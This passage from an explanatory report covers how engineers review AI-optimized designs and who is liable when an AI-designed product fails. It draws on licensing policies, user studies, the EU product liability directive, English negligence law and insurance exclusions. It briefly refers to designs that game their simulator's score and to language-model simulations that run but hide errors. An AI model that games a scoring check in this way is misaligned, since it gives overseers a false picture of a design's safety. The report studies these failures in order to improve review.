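The NCEES statement is the most useful of these for optimized designs because it calls for a check that doesn't depend on the software. ASCE's policy specifies who is responsible but doesn't describe a review. The policy says AI "cannot be held accountable", which is a good reason to keep a person in charge but doesn't show that the person will find the errors.

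Surveyors abroad have a more uniform system. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, based in Britain, issued a single AI standard for all its members, due to take effect on March 9, 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025). The comparison is loose because the standard is for surveyors, not engineers, but an American engineer licensed in Texas, North Carolina and Idaho has three different texts to consult.

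*Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, AI consultancies, insurance and law, and licensing bodies. All the groups agreed that engineers remain responsible for AI-assisted work. One public client cared little whether a firm used AI but said, "I care whether the answer is right." The institute chose participants for their range of perspectives and cautions that their agreement doesn't measure opinion across the profession.

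The ACEC Research Institute recommends that engineers record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's assumptions, rather than document every exchange with it. That record would help a later reviewer more than a log of thousands of rejected shapes. The institute also expects review to get harder as AI improves, because the remaining errors will be subtler.

State boards seldom see how carefully an engineer reviewed a design. Evans reports that North Carolina's board had 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and more than 41,000 licensees, including firms. Of the engineering cases, 47 percent came from members of the public and 21 percent from other professional engineers. A board that depends on complaints will probably never hear about a skipped review if the design happens to be sound.

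### Checking the result without retracing the search

The main objection to the duty is that nobody can meaningfully review an automated search. At one minute per design, looking at the 4,096 wings in a single WingBench surrogate search would take 68 hours. Even the winning design can be hard to review. In a conventional frame, an engineer can usually see the purpose of each member, so a missing brace stands out. A strut in an optimized lattice may be there only because removing it worsened the score.

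The best reply is that an engineer can check the result without retracing the search. Take the two-legged steel frame that replaced the vertical post in the topology optimization example. It holds a machine that presses down with 4,000 newtons at a point 1 meter above the floor, and each leg leans 15 degrees. Whatever software proposed the frame, the engineer can calculate the force in each leg:

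4,000 / (2 × cos 15°) ≈ 2,070 newtons

Each leg has a cross-section of about 193 square millimeters, so the stress is about 11 megapascals, which is very low for steel. The engineer then checks for buckling from front to back, the direction in which the legs don't brace each other. If the legs are square bars fixed firmly to the floor, with nothing holding the top, each one buckles at

π² × *E* × *I* / (4 × *L*²) ≈ 1,430 newtons

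Here *E* is the stiffness of steel (200,000 megapascals), *I* is the cross-section's resistance to bending (about 3,110 mm⁴) and *L* is the length of the leg (1,035 millimeters). The machine loads each leg beyond this limit, so the frame would collapse forward or backward even if nobody pushed it. The engineer finds this fault with two short formulas, but a search that scored only stiffness within the plane of the frame would miss it.

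A lattice takes more work to check. The engineer can confirm that the forces at the supports balance the loads, and can divide the force across any cut by the area of metal there to get an average stress. But an average can miss a local peak, so the engineer also needs a load test or a simulation with a finer mesh, preferably in a program the search didn't use.

A new simulation can also run without an error message and still be wrong. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), researchers had language models write simulations of mechanisms and flexible bodies. The eight best open-weight models produced no working simulation for an average of 9.9 percent of tasks. For another 17.1 percent, they produced one that ran but contained physical or geometric errors that were hard to detect, so about 19 percent of the simulations that ran were wrong.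 The study generated 94,565 files, too many for people to evaluate. The researchers suggest comparing independently created simulations, possibly made with different programs.

The same study gives a reason to use AI as an extra reviewer. The best proprietary model found roughly as many human errors in the task definitions and reference solutions as it made itself on tasks at the first two levels. An engineer could use such a model to look for mistakes in a list of loads, then decide which of its objections are valid.

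Whether independent checks satisfy North Carolina's guidelines depends on what "reproducing the output" means. If it means arriving at the same shape without AI, hardly any engineer could seal a complicated design from a language-model agent. If it means confirming the calculated stresses and movements without AI, the duty is demanding but possible. The second reading makes more sense, since the public needs the structure to be strong and doesn't benefit from an engineer's ability to redraw it. But under the guidelines, the engineer should also be able to understand the results fully, and there is no definition of full understanding for a shape with no readable rationale.

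The engineer who checked the frame still had to think of front-to-back movement before checking for it. The list of loads, limits and assumptions is therefore the most valuable thing to review in an automated search. It applies to every candidate and may fit on a few pages. The engineer should review it before the search begins, and again afterwards, using the winning shape to look for what the list left out.

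Firms may try to cut the cost of review even when the workload is manageable. Suppose a design takes 40 hours to draft and 8 to review. If AI reduces drafting to 2 hours, review rises from 17 percent of the work to 80 percent, and a firm under pressure will try to cut it next. The ACEC Research Institute advises project managers not to let schedules compromise engineering judgment, but it doesn't estimate how much time a proper review needs.

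### How well people catch the errors

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in AI-generated designs and counted how many licensed engineers caught them. The closest evidence is *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 people with mechanical engineering backgrounds used Autodesk's generative-design software to design a light, strong bracket for a ship's engine. The participants knew Autodesk's ordinary CAD program but had never used its generative tool, and some were still students.

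Each participant entered the loads and limits, waited about half an hour for the software to produce around 20 designs, then either picked three or changed the settings and tried again. The researchers scored the best of the three on five criteria, such as strength and clearance around the bolts.

| | No help | Help from a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 15 |
| Entered the loads correctly | 0 | 8 |
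| Final design passed the stress analysis | 0 | 11 |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

All five people who worked alone therefore entered the wrong loads and still submitted designs. This is a serious warning about untrained users, but it is weak evidence about experienced ones. Mechanical engineers who tried the task in a pilot completed it without help.

The voice assistant was a person typing messages, and in one version that person could only ask questions. One participant had reversed the loads and corrected them after the assistant asked which side of the bracket held the engine's weight. Another remembered that a ship's movement would push the bracket sideways. But the first participant later changed the loads back, for the worse, after the assistant asked what would happen if they were wrong. Two others ignored direct warnings about their loads. A reviewer can help a lot, but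 the designer still has to recognize which objections are right.

Reviewers may also do worse when they have many designs to compare. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to pick the best AI-generated drone from 2, 8 or 16 options. The students were less accurate with 8 or 16 options than with 2. Chance explains some of that drop, since a guess is right half the time with 2 options and one time in 16 with 16. The three sets also came with different design problems, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

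The students chose most accurately when they saw only performance figures. Adding a picture made them less accurate, largely because they moved toward symmetrical, conventional drones. In the two-option problem, 55 of the 155 people who had picked the odd-looking drone from its figures switched after seeing it. One student wrote that the drone with the best statistics probably wouldn't work in real life.

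But the correct answers came from a simulator, so a student who rightly suspected that it had overrated a strange drone would have lost marks for saying so. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may have revealed things the simulator left out, such as how easy a drone would be to repair. The experiment therefore shows that pictures change people's choices, but not whether they make people better or worse at spotting a gamed design.

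The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favorably. Data labeling is very different from engineering, but correcting an optimized structure can take days of new simulations, so engineers may be even more tempted to accept a flawed one.

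Human designs also need review. *Checking Models in Structural Design*, a 1989 study, attributes a large proportion of structural failures to human error in design and says that adequate checking could have prevented many of them. It distinguishes self-checking, an independent detailed check and a quick overview. Engineer A gave the plans something close to a quick overview and no longer had the mentor who might have checked them independently.

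### Products that need no seal

Much product design in the United States is done without a licensed engineer. Most states have an industrial exemption, which generally lets a manufacturer's employees design its products without a license, though the details vary. A company can usually design and sell a car, a stent or a shelf bracket without anyone sealing the drawings. Its engineers may be just as skilled and careful as licensed ones, but they don't have to show a licensing board that they were in responsible charge.

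Under the exemption, the law usually doesn't require a licensed engineer to review a bracket's design, though the manufacturer can load a dozen samples until they break. A bridge needs a licensed engineer, who can't test a dozen bridges and must rely mainly on calculation. Cars, aircraft and medical devices must also meet their own safety regulations. For an ordinary shelf bracket, the main safeguards are the manufacturer's testing and the prospect of a lawsuit if the bracket fails.

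## Who is liable when an AI-designed product fails

Under product liability law, the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the manufacturer was careful. A 1985 directive introduced this rule across what is now the European Union. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extends the rule to software and to the files that control 3D printers, and makes it easier for injured people to prove a claim. It has no separate category for AI-designed products, so the same rules apply to a bracket whether an optimizer or a person designed it.

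The new directive covers products that companies first supply in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original text covered products first supplied after December 9, and the 1985 directive covers only products supplied before December 9, so neither would have covered a product first supplied on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

A directive binds governments, and each must turn it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had done so about four months before the deadline. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and that Austria still had no government bill on December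 4. Germany's law brings the total to at least four. Sweden's new act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from its parliament.

The delays matter because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that hasn't yet implemented the directive, an injured person would have to rely on the older national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

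### Products, files and information

The directive's definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and "digital manufacturing files", which let a machine make an object automatically. One example in the directive's introductory recitals is a defective CAD file used to 3D-print an object that hurts someone. Information and most services are not products. A design firm that sells a printable file is therefore a manufacturer, while a firm that sends a stress report or a paper drawing probably isn't, even if both made the same mistake.

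Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The exemption probably covers the makers of CalculiX, the free stress-analysis program that checked the language-model agents' CAD parts.

An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a defective component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. A company counts as a product's manufacturer if it hires others to design or make the product, or if it puts its own name on it. When several parties are liable, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

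Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and they can claim for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Whether a product is defective depends on its safety, not its performance. Many of the gamed designs in earlier sections would therefore give nobody a claim, because a wing with 5 percent too much drag or a solar structure that collects too little energy only costs its owner money.

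### A bracket that nobody tested sideways

Suppose a company sells a wall bracket for hanging plants. It hires a design firm, which runs an optimizer with a single load case, a 10-kilogram plant hanging from the tip. The firm sends back a file for a steel 3D printer. The design is a flat arm 200 millimeters long, 30 millimeters deep and 2 millimeters thick. The plant causes a peak stress of about 65 megapascals, roughly a quarter of what ordinary structural steel can withstand.

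Nobody entered a sideways load, and the arm is 15 times weaker in that direction. A sideways push of 25 newtons at the tip, the weight of about 2.5 kilograms, is enough to start bending it permanently. A visitor bumps it with her shoulder, the arm folds, and the pot falls and breaks her foot.

The company that sold the bracket is liable if the visitor proves her injury, the defect and the link between them. She doesn't have to explain the optimizer or find out who forgot the load. The court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the bracket, and under the recitals, that includes lapses of concentration and the behavior of children. Bumping into a bracket at shoulder height would clearly count. A label reading "vertical loads only" would not protect the company from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Blaming the design firm would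 not reduce what the company owes her either.

The design firm supplied a printable file, so the visitor can also claim from the firm as the manufacturer of a defective file. The firm's best defense is an exemption for component makers whose part was defective because of the main manufacturer's design or instructions. If the company's brief gave only the plant's weight, the firm could say that it followed the brief. But a court might not accept that a file is a component of the bracket printed from it, and leaving sideways loads out of the brief is not the same as telling the firm to ignore them.

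The visitor's claim against the **software supplier** is her weakest. The optimizer is a product too, but it correctly solved the problem that the firm entered. Her claim would be stronger if the software had chosen the loads itself, as the agent in MechFoundry did, if a bug had made it underestimate the stress, or if the supplier had advertised it as producing safe parts. Even then, the supplier could argue that the program's output was only information, and no court has yet decided how widely that argument applies.

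### When a court may presume a defect

Once the visitor has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence. That would include the optimizer's settings, any test results and the list of load cases, which would be very damaging to the company if it had only one entry.

The court must presume that the bracket was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the bracket broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Once the court accepts that the bracket was defective, it must also presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

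Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's inner workings. Reed Smith reports that wording proposed by Finland and Sweden may set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows a lower threshold.

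This presumption may help the visitor little, because an expert can push an identical bracket sideways and see that it folds. It could help a patient with an optimized stent much more, since the patient would have to show whether the stent's shape, the metal or the surgery caused the injury.

### The defense that nobody could have known

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge then accessible, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is not a defense.

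Engineers have known for centuries how a thin strip bends, so the bracket company would lose on this point. The defense should also fail for most of the simulator errors described in earlier sections, since a finer mesh or a physical test would have exposed them. The legal test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a company could not excuse a weak lattice by arguing that nobody could follow the search that produced it. Loading a sample until it broke would have revealed the weakness. The defense is more plausible for slow damage that no known test reveals, such as a new kind of corrosion in a recently developed printing alloy.

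Countries may restrict this defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

### The same bracket in England

The directive does not apply in England, although Northern Ireland must implement it by the same deadline, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. England still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into British law. The visitor could sue the company that sold the bracket under the Act, but she would have to prove the same three things without the new presumptions. The Act covers goods and electricity. English courts have been reluctant to treat software as goods when it arrives without a disk or other physical object, so she would probably have to sue the design firm and the software supplier for negligence.

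In negligence, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that its failure to meet the required standard caused her injury. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a pushchair sleeping bag sprang back and injured a boy's eye. The Court of Appeal found that the retailer was not negligent, because at the time of the accident nobody in the trade could reasonably have been expected to recognize the danger. It still held the retailer liable under the Act, and rejected its defense that nobody could have known of the danger, because a simple test would have revealed how the strap behaved.

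| Defendant | What the visitor must show under the directive | What she must show in England |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sold the bracket | Injury, defect and causation, with help from presumptions | Injury, defect and causation, without those presumptions |
| Design firm | The same, for a defective printable file; if it sent only drawings, usually fault under national law | That a competent firm would have checked a sideways load |
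| Software supplier | That the software itself was unsafe and caused the injury | That the supplier owed her a duty and was careless |

The claim against the design firm looks strong in both systems. An expert witness could testify that competent engineers consider sideways loads on anything fixed to a wall at shoulder height. The negligence claim against the software supplier looks weak, because a professional was supposed to check the program's result before the product reached the visitor.

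### Negligent to use AI, or negligent not to

The standard of care is the skill and diligence that a court expects of a reasonable member of the profession. In England, under the 1957 medical case *Bolam v Friern Hospital*, a professional normally meets this standard by doing what a responsible group of colleagues would have done. A judge can still reject a common practice that has no logical basis.

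Relying on AI can fall below that standard. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (2026), by the accountants Webber and Newkirk, describes an American tax case in which a lawyer cited four earlier cases and the court found that three of the citations appeared to be AI inventions. The paper concludes that the professional or business relying on the output is responsible for such errors, not the AI developer. An engineer who accepts an optimized bracket without looking at its load cases is in much the same position, even without any duty of responsible charge.

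Failing to use a new tool can also be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a 1947 case he put the general idea as a formula. A precaution is required if

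*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a language model can review a list of load cases for $5. In one project in 200 it finds a load the engineers missed, and one such omission in 50 would have led to an injury costing $200,000. The review then prevents an average of $20 in losses per project, so a firm that skips it looks careless. But if the model also raises false alarms that take an engineer half an hour per project to dismiss, at $100 an hour, the total cost rises to $55, which exceeds the losses prevented, and skipping the review is reasonable. In a real case, the parties would probably dispute numbers like these, which nobody has measured for design work.

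An English court would be slower to reach that point. A firm that works without an AI reviewer has a good defense as long as many responsible firms do the same, but the defense gets weaker as more firms adopt one. The bracket firm would struggle to defend itself under either approach, because adding a sideways load case costs almost nothing with or without AI.

### How license terms move the loss

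A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, but businesses can use contracts to divide the loss among themselves. In their licenses, suppliers of engineering software typically describe the program as a tool for trained professionals, tell users to check the results and limit their own liability to roughly a year's fees.

Suppose the visitor's claim is worth €300,000, which the bracket company pays. Its contract with the design firm limits the firm's liability to the fee of €10,000. The firm's software license limits the supplier's liability to €4,000. If everyone recovers as much as the contracts allow, the loss divides as follows:

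| Business | Pays | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket company | €300,000 | €10,000 | €290,000 |
| Design firm | €10,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Software supplier | €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 |

Courts do not always enforce these limits. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many such terms between businesses to be reasonable, and German courts also examine standard terms closely. If the software itself was defective, the visitor could sue the supplier directly for the full €300,000, whatever the license terms. Some suppliers guard against this with an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse them for claims by other people.

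The directive allows one arrangement of this kind, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from that company. The aim given in the recitals is to support innovation by small software firms. This arrangement doesn't apply to the bracket, because the optimizer is not part of the finished product.

### What insurers changed

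Most American manufacturers have commercial general liability insurance, which normally covers injuries from their products. Many insurers base their policies on standard forms from the data company Verisk. In January 2026, Verisk introduced exclusions for claims arising from generative AI, which insurers can choose to add to their policies. One version excludes claims for bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation, and another applies specifically to products and completed work.

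The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system that learned from data and can create content such as text, images or code. Ordinary topology optimization doesn't learn from data, so the exclusion should not apply to it. The exclusion probably would apply to a language-model agent that writes CAD programs. It is less certain to apply to a neural network that draws structures, because a court would have to decide whether a layout of material counts as content. The bracket company could therefore lose coverage because of a tool its design firm used without telling it.

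Design firms have a separate policy, professional liability insurance, for mistakes in their services. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion, for almost any use of AI, to apply to these policies and to those that protect company directors. Other insurers have kept the coverage but ask more questions when a firm applies or renews, such as which tasks it uses AI for, who checks the output and whether its contracts mention AI. A false answer can give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

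European businesses may have gaps in their insurance for a different reason, because their policies may predate the wider definition of a product. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) urged insurance brokers in December to act immediately, because the new law could leave businesses with uninsured risks. Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance against the directive's longer list of liable businesses and types of damage.

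It is too early to tell how much these changes matter. An exclusion has little effect if few insurers adopt it, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover, rather than exclude, some losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected.

### No judgment so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision about an AI-designed physical product. Injury claims take time to reach judgment, and most settle. A case may also have gone unnoticed, because a court can find a bracket defective without asking what software designed it.

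The closest court decisions are about software as the product. In May 2025, for instance, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The ruling may help someone suing a software supplier, but a chatbot that talks directly to its user is very different from an optimizer that a professional operates.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the center-right thought the EU's existing AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The product liability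 directive already covers the charger, whoever or whatever designed it. The 2022 proposal was not meant for cases in which a person acts on an AI system's advice, so it would probably not have helped the visitor either.

### More tests or more disclaimers

Liability gives the company that sells the bracket a good reason to test it. Suppose it sells 50,000 brackets, one in 10,000 injures somebody, and the average claim is €30,000. The expected cost of claims is €150,000, while testing a dozen samples by pushing them sideways might cost €1,000. Even if only one injured person in five makes a claim, the test is worth €30,000 to the company. A disclaimer on the box gives the company almost no protection in the EU, since it does not bind the injured person.

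For the design firm and the software supplier, a disclaimer is often a better investment than testing. It takes a lawyer a few hours to write, applies to every customer and shifts most of the loss to somebody else. This has some benefit, because the loss falls on the company that has the part and can test it most easily. But the design firm knows more about which loads the optimizer considered, and a low limit on its liability gives it less reason to share that information. Insurance exclusions could also discourage testing, because a company that loses its coverage may find it cheaper to ban AI in its contracts than to test every part.

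The duty to disclose evidence has mixed effects too. A record of the loads a firm considered helps the firm if it was careful, but helps the visitor if it was careless. A firm that never wrote down its load cases has nothing to disclose, and the court presumes a defect only when a defendant withholds evidence it has. The visitor could still argue that the missing records made her claim excessively difficult to prove, though for a bracket she would do better to test another one.

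The directive will probably lead to more testing of consumer goods that are inexpensive to test until they break, and to more disclaimers from businesses that supply designs and software. No study has yet measured either effect for AI-designed products. The financial incentive works only for dangers that somebody thinks of. A company that tests its bracket by hanging heavier and heavier plants from it will spend money on testing and still not learn whether the bracket breaks when pushed sideways.
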